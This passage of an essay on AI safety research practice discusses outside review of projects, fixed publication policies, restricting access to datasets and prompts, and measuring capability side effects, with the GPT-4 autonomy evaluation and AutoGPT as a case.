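**Outside review before starting.** A review causes little disruption before a team has hired anyone or promised results. Public criticism of work on conceptual reasoning came after that stage. Cooper announced the group's benchmarks in August 2026, before the posts that argued for such work in full, and williawa's reply to the case for it appeared on 27 November. Earlier criticism might not have changed the project, but it could have influenced which skills the benchmarks reward.

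The best argument for review is that overconfident groups are the most likely to go ahead, but no study has shown that reviewers estimate side effects well. Safety researchers in TASTE agreed little about proposals before discussing them, so a team should ask several reviewers and have them discuss the proposal with each other. If Williams is right that the AI safety movement is close to AI companies, some reviewers should have no ties to a lab.

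A research team can set its publication policy in advance, because researchers who have just made an exciting discovery are badly placed to decide whether to keep it private. The policy could be to publish safety results by default, but to show any method that improves coding or planning to two named outsiders first.

Even describing a safety test can speed up capabilities work. In 2023, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described a test in which evaluators let the model run in a loop and use tools, to see whether it could act on its own. According to one forum commenter, this may have inspired the developers of AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that worked in a similar loop. The commenter thought the description probably made no more than a few weeks' difference, because many others were building such agents. The commenter also thought the benefits of the evaluations were much larger. A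 fixed policy might well have allowed publication, but with fewer details of the setup.

**Sharing datasets but not methods.** The spread of RLHF and the weak carry-over from imitation training in the 2025 experiments both support this practice.

The conceptual reasoning group has controlled access to its data since an early version. In *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the group called the dataset "half-baked" and offered it to "mission-aligned projects". It also offered, on request, prompts that make models better at criticising conceptual arguments. Cooper and colleagues now use a request form for their main dataset. Nobody has measured how well such controls work. Prompts need more care than a dataset because they are closer to a method. A dataset with an automatic grader also needs more care, because a developer can train a model directly against the grader.

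**Measuring gains as well as losses.** Under the 2022 rule, researchers should test general capabilities whenever they test safety. A team can do this whether or not it accepts speed-ups in exchange for safety. This practice has better evidence than the others, since training experiments have repeatedly found effects outside the subject of the training. A team that tests early, on a small model, can still change its data or stop before it has anything to publish. But the same training may affect a frontier model differently, so a good result on a small model should lower the team's estimate of the risk only somewhat.
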